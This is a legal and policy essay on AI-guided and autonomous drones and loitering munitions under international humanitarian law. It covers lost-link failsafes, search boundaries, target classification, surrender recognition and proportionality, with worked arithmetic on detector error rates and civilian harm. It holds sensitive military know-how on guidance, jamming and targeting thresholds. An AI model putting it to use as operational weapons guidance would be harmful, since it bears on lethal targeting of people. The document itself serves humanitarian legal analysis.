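If a free-search drone loses its link and flies on at 100 km/h, after *t* hours it may be anywhere within 100*t* kilometres of where it lost the link, so the area it can reach is π(100*t*)² square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the time, from about 9 square kilometres after one minute to about 3,500 after twenty.

The drone cannot inspect all 3,500 square kilometres. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, it will see about 0.3 square kilometres in one minute and 6.7 in twenty. The number of vehicles it sees, and so the expected number of mistakes, grows only in proportion to the time. But the commander does not know which strip the drone will fly along. The ICRC expects users to assess the whole area in which a weapon is active, so the commander would have to know about the traffic in all 3,500 square kilometres, even though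 the drone will search less than seven of them.

Civilians also move. A car travelling at 50 km/h can arrive from 17 kilometres away within twenty minutes, but from only 0.8 kilometres away within one minute. The table shows how much ground the commander would have to know about in each case.

| Limits on the drone | Area the drone can reach (km²) | That area plus the ground from which a car could enter it (km²) |
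|---|---|---|
| One minute, no boundary | 9 | 20 |
| Twenty minutes, no boundary | 3,500 | 7,900 |
| Twenty minutes, inside a square 3 km wide | 9 | 1,100 |
| Five minutes, inside a square 3 km wide | 9 | 110 |

A boundary lets the commander find out what is in the area at launch, because a reconnaissance drone can survey nine square kilometres beforehand. It helps much less with later arrivals, which could still come from anywhere in the 1,100 square kilometres shown in the third row. Cutting the time from twenty minutes to five reduces that area to 110 square kilometres, which an army might be able to watch, at least along the roads. The ICRC similarly says that relevant changes become more likely as the area and duration of an operation grow.

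These limits restore only part of the user's foresight. They let the commander choose a square without lorries, but they do not improve the classifier, so a lorry already in the square when the drone arrives is in as much danger as before.

A boundary also works only if the drone can determine its position, and jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link. If a drone without GPS estimates its position from its airspeed and heading and does not detect a wind of 10 km/h, it will drift about 170 metres in one minute and 3.3 kilometres in twenty, which is more than the width of its square. Cameras can help by comparing successive views of the ground, and CSIS reports that ZIR's drone completed a three-mile test flight this way and returned to its starting point. A timer needs no outside signal, so a time limit should be more reliable than a boundary under jamming.

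### Hit rates in Ukraine

According to CSIS, attacks by remotely piloted drones succeed 10 to 20% of the time, while attacks by drones with autonomous navigation succeed 70 to 80% of the time. CSIS says drones with autonomous navigation often need one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine for remotely piloted drones.

Kirichenko (2025) gives a similar success rate for AI-guided drones, about 80%, but puts manual ones at 30 to 50%. The difference in the manual rates may come from pilot skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. If so, guidance roughly doubles the success rate of a highly skilled pilot and helps an ordinary one much more.

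CSIS's study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. Interviews are weaker evidence than a trial in which the same crews attack similar targets with and without guidance. Units may also save guided drones for clearer targets, which could make guidance look more effective than it is. A large gain is still plausible because guidance removes the main causes of failure (jamming, signal delay and pilot error), but the exact figures deserve little weight.

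Claims about moving targets are less consistent. According to CSIS, ZIR's system can hit vehicles travelling at up to 64 km/h, and the VGI-9, a widely used rival, can hit them at up to 80 km/h. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The systems may be able to hit moving vehicles in good conditions but not reliably at the front. This matters to civilians because a drone that loses a moving lorry will still come down somewhere or hit something else.

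AI-guided drones were rare at first. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. If Ukraine came anywhere near that goal, attacks that nobody can call off in their last seconds have become routine.

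None of these rates measures how often guided drones hit the wrong thing. At a 75% success rate, 25 of every 100 attacks fail, and the legal question depends heavily on whether those drones fell in fields or struck houses. Nobody seems to have published that breakdown for either guided or manual drones.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is the clearest documented case of civilian deaths. It is more serious than the Bumblebee case because nobody confirmed the particular target, and the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have intervened at any point in its search. But one strike cannot show how common such mistakes are.

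Gault (2026) goes further in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writing that Russian drones in Ukraine are "deciding which humans to kill" and linking to a New York Times report of August 2026. This claim conflicts with the views of experts Larson cited the day after the Times report. The Zaporizhzhia strike does not support it either, because that drone was apparently seeking propane tanks.

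### Missiles that never had a link, and drones that fall

Defenders of these weapons point out that armies have used fire-and-forget missiles for decades. A soldier locks an anti-tank missile on to a vehicle and fires, and many of these missiles cannot be recalled after launch. If using them is lawful, they argue, it is hard to see why using a drone that loses its link ten seconds before impact should not be.

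For lock-on drones, this is a good argument. The ICRC itself distinguishes autonomous weapons from those whose user chooses the specific target, time and place at launch, "even if there may be a time-delay in reaching the target". A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 km/h may take longer to arrive than a missile would, but it still arrives in well under a minute.

The argument does not carry over to weapons that search, because a person has seen the particular vehicle an anti-tank missile is fired at, but nobody has seen the particular target of a bounded-search or free-search drone. Some older missiles also search, and they have sometimes found the wrong target. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, British warships used decoys against two Argentine Exocet missiles, which then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the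 British forces. That ship was probably a lawful target, but the missiles' radar seekers could not have distinguished it from a hospital ship. Weapons were therefore picking new targets beyond anyone's control long before machine learning. Software can now do this among vehicles and buildings on land, where there are usually far more civilian objects nearby than at sea.

Another reply is that a manual drone is dangerous when jammed, because it may crash anywhere with its explosives on board. Terminal guidance does reduce this danger. If CSIS's figures are roughly right, operators lose seven or eight armed manual drones before destroying one target, but at most one guided drone. The lost drones can hurt people when they fall, or later if they do not explode on impact.

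However, a falling drone is much less likely to hit a vehicle than one that searches for vehicles. Suppose a square kilometre contains ten civilian lorries and no military ones. A drone that falls at a random point has about a 0.3% chance of landing within ten metres of a lorry. A searching drone that inspects all ten, with a 2% chance of mistaking each for a target, has an 18% chance of attacking one. The risk of a manual drone being jammed is therefore a good reason to prefer a lock-on drone, but not a searching one.

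### What the drone should do when the signal stops

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that ZIR uses, lets its owner choose whether a drone that loses radio control returns, lands or continues its programmed mission. Armed drones have a few more options, and each can fail in a different way.

- The drone can continue to a target that a person has locked. This is reasonable when the lock is a few seconds old and the target has stayed in view. The longer the remaining flight, the more may have changed.
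- It can turn back until the link returns. Against a portable jammer this takes only a few hundred metres, and about ten seconds later the pilot may be able to see and steer again. Against jamming over a wide area it may never work, so the drone needs a second instruction.
- It can fly home. This saves a reusable drone, but it brings live explosives back to the people who launched it and may lead the enemy to them. The drone must also be able to find its way without GPS.
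- It can land and disarm itself. If the disarming fails, the drone becomes an unexploded bomb that a child may pick up.
- It can blow itself up in the air. Nothing is left for the enemy to copy, but the drone explodes wherever the jammer happened to cut the link, which may be above a street.
- It can search for a new target, which gives the army the best chance of a hit and the commander the least idea of what the hit will be.

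An army has a strong military reason to avoid any option that ends the attack, because if its drones always abort when they lose contact, a cheap jammer will stop all of them. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept a general rule that drones must abort. Such a rule would also protect few civilians from a lock-on drone in its last ten seconds, because little can change in that time, but it would protect many more if it applied to weapons with twenty minutes of searching left.

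A workable compromise would let a drone finish an attack on a recently locked target and otherwise make it turn back. If contact did not return within, say, a minute, the drone would fly to an uninhabited spot that the commander had chosen beforehand and destroy itself. A bounded-search drone could keep searching without a link, but only inside its area and until its timer ran out. These rules would reduce military effectiveness somewhat and require navigation that works under jamming, but manufacturers are already selling or testing all the necessary technology.

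States set a deadline of this kind in the 1907 convention on sea mines, which requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them. An hour is far too long for a drone, which at 100 km/h could by then be anywhere within 100 km, an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. The ICRC's proposal ties the backup mechanism to the end of the weapon's military purpose rather than to a fixed time. For a drone sent to hunt tanks, that could be long after the link is lost.

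The lawyers who review a weapon and the commanders who use it need to know what it does by default when it loses its link, because changing one setting can turn a lock-on drone into one that searches freely. Testers can check the default by cutting the link at different points in the flight, with and without GPS, and recording where the drone goes. In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to keep their draft text's requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". A test without jamming would hardly be realistic for a weapon that an army means to use in a war like the one in Ukraine.

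## Distinction: telling lawful targets from protected people and objects

Limiting where and for how long a weapon may search protects civilians only if the commander knows what the weapon will treat as a target there. Some anti-tank weapons find tanks by their sound or the ground vibrations they cause, and Wood notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that construction and farm machinery can set them off. A commander who wants to use one near a village where a firm is building a road needs to know that the firm's machinery could trigger it.

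To attack only tanks, the commander has to understand that the target profile describes any heavy tracked vehicle with its engine running. The commander can then predict the weapon's effects by finding out what else nearby fits that description, in this case six bulldozers that work until dusk. He or she can control the weapon by drawing the search area to exclude the road, or by waiting until the drivers have gone home.

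### Legal status and appearance

A weapon can fail at distinction by misidentifying an object, such as by mistaking a bulldozer for a tank. It can also fail when it identifies the object correctly, because legal status often depends on things that no sensor detects. An object's nature, location, purpose or use can make it a military objective, but usually only its nature is visible. The examples in the table come from the ICRC's position paper.

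| Ground | Example | What a sensor would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank or a warship | The type of object |
| Location | A hill | The hill's importance to the fighting at that moment |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | The enemy's plans |
| Use | A hotel that houses troops for a time | Who is staying there now |

The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, and is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. The other looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

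Even if the second weapon's classifier identified that model of truck perfectly, it would match the civilians' trucks every time. More training images would not help, because the trucks differ only in who is driving them and why. This problem is not rare. According to Wood, shortages have led both Russia and Ukraine to use civilian vehicles for supplies, for evacuating the wounded and for rapid assaults, so the same model of van might be carrying an assault team, a casualty or a family.

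Machine learning probably makes this kind of mistake more common, although it does not cause the underlying problem. Older autonomous weapons mostly look for things with a distinctive signal, such as radars and missiles, and engineers would struggle to write a rule that describes a utility truck. A classifier can learn to recognize almost any model of vehicle, so armies can now send autonomous weapons after objects whose legal status depends on their use.

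An object that is a lawful target because of its use can also lose that status before the strike, for example when an army returns a requisitioned bus to its owner. This is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

That restriction is sensible but a little imprecise. A pickup truck with a heavy machine gun bolted to its bed may be a military objective only by use, yet the gun is visible on camera, and so is its removal. Other objects look military but are protected or not worth attacking. Many armies build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers. Destroying a burnt-out tank offers no military advantage, and a tank crew can surrender. A commander needs a target whose status is visible and unlikely to change before the strike, and "by nature" is a good approximation of that.

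### The same detector in two places

Even when a sensor can recognise the target, the share of correct strikes depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In a district with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 20, so just over half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. With 500 of each, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 10, so only about 2% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

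In either district, a flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 47.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.02). In the first district the odds start at 20 to 980, so a flag raises them only to about even. In the second they start at even and rise to 47.5 to 1. If a single-use munition met the vehicles in random order and struck the first one it flagged, it would have about a 51% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in the first district and a 2% chance in the second.

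The table shows what would help in the first district, where 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are military.

| Change to the detector | Correct triggers | Wrong triggers | Share of triggers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| It finds every military vehicle | 20 | 20 | 49% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% of civilian vehicles instead of 2% | 19 | 2 | 9% |
| A second, independent detector of the same quality must agree | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |

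Reducing false alarms protects civilians far more than detecting more tanks, which does almost nothing for them. A second detector also helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two cameras that both identify vehicles by shape will tend to misidentify the same lorry. Wood suggests combining different kinds of sensing, such as radar, sound and heat, whose mistakes should be closer to independent.

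An attack in the first district would be very hard to defend under any reading of the law. An attack in the second might be lawful under Wood's more permissive reading of the rule on indiscriminate attacks, but not under the ICRC's. Both readings would allow the same weapon where there is no civilian traffic. Wood therefore calls reliability assessments "contextual guides" in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024), and thinks they will seldom justify a blanket verdict on a weapon.

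The mix of vehicles can also change after launch. Suppose 480 military vehicles leave the second district while the weapon is still searching. The weapon would trigger correctly on 19 of the 20 that remain, and would still trigger wrongly on 10 of the 500 civilian vehicles. The share of triggers that are wrong would rise from 2% to about a third, with no change in the weapon or its software.

### People as targets

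A tank is a target by nature, but whether a person is a lawful target depends partly on their conduct and physical condition, which can change within seconds. Soldiers are normally lawful targets, but they become protected when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to fight. Civilians lose their normal protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Direct participation depends partly on motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the other side, but remains protected if the aim is personal gain. The two thefts would look the same on camera. Wood accepts that many forms of participation are hard to detect, including acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to fighters.

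For wars in which fighters do not wear uniforms, he proposes that the weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they do something unmistakably hostile, such as aiming a gun at friendly troops. The weapon would not attack the lookout, which is a military disadvantage but not a violation. This rule is much better than attacking anyone with a gun, especially since civilians in failed states often carry guns for protection. It is still not foolproof, because a shopkeeper who shoots at looters is not taking part in the war, yet from above the shooting might look much like an ambush.

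Identifying soldiers is easier in wars between uniformed armies. Sparrow (2015), a philosopher who writes about the ethics of autonomous weapons rather than their legality, suggests in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a weapon might look for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just laid a rifle on the ground and raised both hands would still match that profile. Sparrow offers it only as a way of finding soldiers, and thinks recognising surrender is much harder.

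### Recognising surrender and wounds

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". It also protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat* in the circumstances.

There is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may not be able to tell a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards enemy lines to get help. The ICRC doubts that a general target profile could cover all these cases.

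Wood replies that the law puts the burden on the person surrendering to make that clear. Attackers only have to notice clear signals, which usually come with visible acts such as dropping weapons and raising hands. He argues that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. These claims about the guns' abilities come without a published error rate.

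Sparrow sees two difficulties in recognising surrender. The first is perception, which he expected to remain hard for machines for perhaps decades. Software has since become far better at tracking people's limbs and the objects they hold, though smoke, distance and a drone's small computer still limit it. The second is context, because the same gesture can mean different things in different armies and some surrenders are fake. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers would have a reason to raise them whenever it appeared and resume fighting when it left. If this became common, armies might start to ignore real surrenders.

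It is also unclear how soldiers would surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, which led them to Ukrainian positions, but a pilot was watching through the camera and could judge what they were doing. Sparrow thinks a weapon must be able to recognise surrender even if it cannot take prisoners.

How closely an attacker must check whether an enemy is wounded depends on the information reasonably available to them. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, with the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot. The law therefore expects less of the pilot. This reasoning helps to defend a weapon that strikes from far away, but it is much weaker for a small drone hovering ten metres above a trench, because its camera has roughly the infantryman's view. If a person looking at the drone's images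 would have seen that a soldier was unconscious, an army should not be able to escape its duty to spare him by having nobody look.

Using many of these weapons together makes this worse. If the first drone in a swarm wounds five soldiers and the next drones look for human shapes that give off heat, the later drones may kill the wounded because they still match. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood largely agrees, and thinks these weapons need either at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight or limits on their use, such as a single strike that leaves no chance of attacking the wounded again.

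### Rules that hold fire

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by giving the weapon a conservative rule. Sparrow discusses several such rules that John Canning proposed in American policy debates.

- The weapon attacks only forces that are firing. Anyone who is shooting has clearly not surrendered, so this rule fits the law well. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near. Sparrow counts this as a serious loss of military value, though he concedes that a weapon that silences enemy guns by circling overhead would still be useful.
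- It attacks only other unmanned systems. This removes nearly all concern about surrender, but it leaves the weapon with few targets and requires it to tell a robotic tank from one with a crew.
- It attacks the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. A shot that disables a tank's gun may still kill the crew, so the weapon would still have to recognise surrender.

Soldiers could also carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles but not for every infantryman, let alone militias. A soldier whose beacon broke would still need protection, so the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) explores a related idea for medical units and wounded soldiers, in response to the growing use of weapons that strike from a distance without anyone on site visually checking the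 target. Markings that sensors can read would help most with objects such as ambulances, which keep their protected status for a long time.

Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to recognise or unlikely to matter. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. A submarine can surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag. The American CAPTOR mine released its torpedo only at submerged submarines, so it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered.

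He also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets someone has just observed, from those on a "long leash", which may search for hours. The person launching a tight-leash weapon can check for surrender, but a long-leash weapon would have to detect surrender itself because no person is checking.

The ICRC would go further than any of these rules. In August 2026 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It renewed the call in December on its law and policy blog, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

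Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) rejects the broader claim that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding. Sparrow also sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender. They are probably right, and a classifier that can recognise raised hands is an improvement on a mine, which cannot recognise anything. But what future machines might be able to do does not justify using a weapon today. An army that wants to use an autonomous weapon against people should have to show how often the weapon misses a surrender, in tests that include wounded soldiers, improvised white flags and poor light. Without that evidence, the ICRC's doubts about these weapons are well founded even under existing law, except perhaps where the weapon attacks only people who are firing.

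Sparrow suggests three standards for how often an autonomous weapon may fail to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects: as often as soldiers actually do in combat, as often as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost never. The second seems closest to the law, which protects people whom the attacker should have recognised. The first would allow errors that real soldiers make through negligence, and the third is stricter than the legal standard for people.

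### How sure an attacker must be

IHL does not set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. On the ICRC's reading, the attacker must ask whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, which also does not specify how much doubt is enough to rule one out.

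Courts and military lawyers usually ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available. The idea goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because it judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

The United States has changed its position on doubt about whether a target is protected. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). One argument against a presumption was that it might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Under the 2023 revision, as quoted in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available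 information indicates that they are military objectives. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier manual had all but stated the presumption, according to an argument presented in a Lawfare article. The Department of Defense also stressed when it released the revision that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments. An attack can therefore be lawful despite some doubt, as another Lieber Institute article, *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, also maintains.

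Governments can set stricter standards than the law requires. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a policy for drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities that required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. The policy covered a small number of planned strikes, and no army applies that standard to ordinary battles.

A classifier's raw score is not a probability, but developers can calibrate the classifier by adjusting its scores until about 90% of the test objects that score 0.9 really are military. The scores are then right for the mix of objects in the test. If half the test vehicles were military, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In the district where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 20/980, or about 0.18 to 1, which is only about a 16% chance that the vehicle is military.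 To be 90% sure there, the commander would need a threshold of about 0.998.

A commander who knows the local traffic can make this correction before launch. The harder problem is that even a score of 0.99 for "utility truck" indicates only the type of vehicle, not whether it is a lawful target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the American manual's view that objects with both civilian and military uses "are either military objectives or they are not".

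*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) adds that an attacker needs good grounds for a judgment about a target, even if the judgment is correct. In its example, a combatant correctly takes someone for a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The charity also treats fighters, so the combatant was right by luck. The paper applies this to a drone that normally combines its own image recognition with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming leaves the drone with only its camera, its remaining grounds may be too weak and it may have to withdraw. Its classifier's score would not show this, because jamming does not change the camera image.

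A reasonable commander can still rely partly on a machine's confidence score, provided that the commander knows what mix of objects the score was tuned for and has determined the target's legal status separately. Soldiers' confidence is often badly calibrated too, and testers can check a machine's scores far more easily than a gunner's hunches.

Engineers can also program the software to take a second look when a classification is uncertain, as a pilot might circle back over a vehicle. If a vehicle scores between, say, 0.5 and 0.998, the weapon could view it from another angle and leave it alone if the result is still uncertain. The army would miss some enemy tanks this way and waste some battery. A second look could show whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor, but often not who is inside a van.

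## Proportionality and precautions: judging civilian harm in advance

A weapon can correctly identify a tank, strike it, and kill the passengers of a passing bus. The rule of distinction may allow this, since the tank is a lawful target, but the rule of proportionality may not. To apply that rule, an attacker has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

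### What software can estimate

Software helps most with estimating harm, because much of that work is physics and counting. For a planned strike, analysts combine the warhead's blast and fragment pattern with the type of building and the number of people likely to be inside at that hour. Armed forces call this collateral-damage estimation.

Indirect harm is harder to estimate. The ICRC counts all harm from an attack that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however much later or farther away it occurs. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Without a model of the grid, a commander can expect a blackout but can say little about how long it will last or whom it will hurt. AI software that models the grid can estimate the blackout's length, map the affected districts and project the effects on water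 supply and hospitals.

Such projections can also mislead, because the data often leave out improvised wartime repairs and the informal routes that aid convoys use. If a clinic runs on a makeshift cable from the next district, the model may show it as unaffected when that district loses power. Geairon warns that software can hide serious harm in this way while appearing precise. She also thinks that AI raises the standard of diligence the law expects, since a commander whose software has shown a hospital losing power can hardly call that outcome unforeseeable.

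Military advantage depends more on military plans than on physical facts. It must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains, and the ICRC notes that destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the wider situation changes. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the day enemy tanks are due to cross it and none a week later. Software can take account of the commander's plan only if someone has entered it and kept it up to date.

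There is no agreed formula for judging whether civilian harm is excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh the two alike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. But that number only determined who had to approve a strike, so killing 29 civilians to destroy a single lorry would still have been excessive.

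*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, SIPRI, 2021) reports that governments disagree about whether a machine could ever make the proportionality judgement. Some see a technical problem and think a weapon could apply measurable indicators of harm and advantage as its user intended, if engineers can find them. Others believe that deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires a human value judgement, however good the technology becomes.

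Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that several experts at SIPRI's later workshop pointed out that users would have to be willing to put numbers on the things they value. A weapon that uses such a number applies a judgement that a person made earlier, with particular circumstances in mind. Those circumstances may have changed by the time the weapon strikes.

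### A road at four and at seven in the morning

The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the expected civilian harm at activation, before anyone knows where or when its strikes will happen, whereas someone who aims a weapon judges the harm from attacking one target at a more or less known time.

Suppose a commander activates a loitering munition at 4 a.m. It will spend four hours searching a stretch of road for one type of self-propelled gun. A gun of this type has been shelling a bridge that the commander's troops will cross at 5 a.m. A reconnaissance drone shows the road is empty. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the explosion kills everyone within 50 metres and that each car carries 1.5 people on average.

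Dividing the number of cars per hour by their speed gives the number of cars per kilometre. Multiplying that by the 0.1 km of road within range, and then by 1.5, gives the expected number of deaths.

| Time of the strike | Traffic | Expected civilian deaths | What destroying the gun achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 10 cars an hour at 50 km/h | 0.03 | Protects the troops about to cross |
| 5 to 6 | 50 cars an hour at 50 km/h | 0.15 | Protects the troops as they cross |
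| 6 to 7 | 400 cars an hour at 40 km/h | 1.5 | Protects the supplies that follow them |
| 7 to 8 | 1,000 cars an hour at 20 km/h | 7.5 | Little, because the gun has broken down and is on its way to a repair yard |

After seven, the expected harm is 250 times what it was at activation, and most of the advantage is gone. If the munition struck then, it would still hit the right type of gun, which is a military objective by nature. Restricting autonomous weapons to such targets, as the ICRC proposes, would not address the traffic or the gun's changing importance.

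The commander should not average the four hours, because a strike in the last hour would be very hard to defend. If the strike is equally likely at any time, the expected toll is 2.3 deaths, which might seem acceptable for a gun that threatens a river crossing. But the ICRC's rule is that every possible strike must comply, so an acceptable average would not justify a strike in the last hour. Ending the search at six would reduce the expected toll to 0.09 deaths and still cover the whole crossing.

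The commander has to take commuters into account because they are predictable, but not a column of refugees that nobody could have expected at half past four. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that harm does not violate the law if it results from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the attacker took reasonable care.

There is no agreement on how far ahead of an attack a person may make the judgement. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded the view that human judgement has to be close in time to the attack to be meaningful. The United States and Britain accept a longer gap if the technology and the circumstances allow it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the dominant view sets no fixed limit, but the gap should be shorter where conditions are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. A judgement about a closed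 military zone in a desert might remain valid for days, but on this road it remains valid for about two hours.

This problem comes from autonomy and delay, because a munition that found the gun by following a simple written rule would endanger the same commuters. Machine learning makes the problem more common only by widening the range of targets.

### One attack or ten

The result also depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the UN talks, argues that a single firing may be only part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack.

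This argument is older than autonomous weapons. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and several other states have long maintained that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "as a whole". *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) notes that many disagreements about these weapons are long-standing legal disagreements that the weapons amplify. Autonomous weapons amplify this one because a single activation can lead to many strikes in different places.

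Suppose a reusable drone will strike ten rocket launchers, once each. Nine of the launchers stand in empty fields. The tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill eight people. Suppose also, for illustration, that a reasonable commander would accept up to three civilian deaths to destroy one launcher.

In another deployment, the drone attacks ten air-defence radars whose coverage overlaps, with one expected death at each. Destroying a single radar achieves nothing, because its neighbours cover the gap. Destroying all ten opens the way for the attacker's aircraft. The commander would accept 20 deaths to achieve that.

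| How the commander counts | Ten launchers, one beside flats | Ten overlapping radars |
|---|---|---|
| The whole deployment is one attack | 8 deaths, limit 30: lawful | 10 deaths, limit 20: lawful |
| Each strike is judged entirely alone | 8 deaths at the flats, limit 3: unlawful | 1 death at each radar, limit 0: unlawful |
| Each strike is judged with its share of the combined advantage | 8 deaths at the flats, limit 3: unlawful | 1 death at each radar, limit 2: lawful |

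The last row is close to the ICRC's position. Under that position, the user can assess a strike's advantage in light of the whole attack if the strikes belong to a concerted operation with definite limits. The ICRC's example is loitering weapons sent against the radars of an air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike has to be justified by its own advantage.

This seems the best way to count, because it includes gains that exist only in combination but does not let nine harmless strikes offset a terrible one. The choice may matter less in practice than it appears from the table, because a commander who counts the launchers as one attack must still take feasible precautions. If the search area can be drawn to exclude the flats, the commander must draw it that way.

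The start and end of an attack matter because a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an attack might begin when someone comes into direct danger, but this is hard to apply. A mine could be said to endanger a driver as soon as a soldier lays it, or only when the car approaches. They also cite the 1996 protocol on mines, which treats placing a mine as using it. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent to placing a mine is probably activation, except perhaps for a weapon that starts searching only when it reaches its area. The attack could end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of ammunition or stops searching.

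The United States takes a narrower view of activation, but it also expects the commander to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, so both sides want a human judgement at activation.

### The duties in Article 57

An attack can be proportionate and still unlawful if the attacker failed to take a feasible precaution. "Feasible" means practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Article 57 lists the precautions, and most of them apply differently when no person has chosen the target.

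Because the commander has no particular gun to verify when activating the weapon, they have to check the target profile and what else on the road might match it. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and colleagues quote, it calls for "even greater caution" when the attacker has no direct view of the target.

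**Choice of weapon.** A warhead that killed people within 10 metres instead of 50 would reduce the expected deaths after seven from 7.5 to 1.5. The ICRC thinks that if two autonomous weapons are available, the duty to minimise civilian harm may require using the one that lets a person intervene quickly.

The same duty can favour autonomy. The American paper considers a force that needs to keep enemy troops out of an area. It could lay a marked minefield or fire artillery, but a weapon that recognised enemy forces might be more discriminate than either, so using it might itself be a precaution. The argument is strong if mines and artillery are the only alternatives, but weak if the force could send a remotely piloted drone instead.

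When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If one enemy gun is in a field and another is in a village, a gunner can aim at the one in the field. With a munition that strikes the first gun it finds, the commander has to make that choice beforehand by leaving the village out of the search area.

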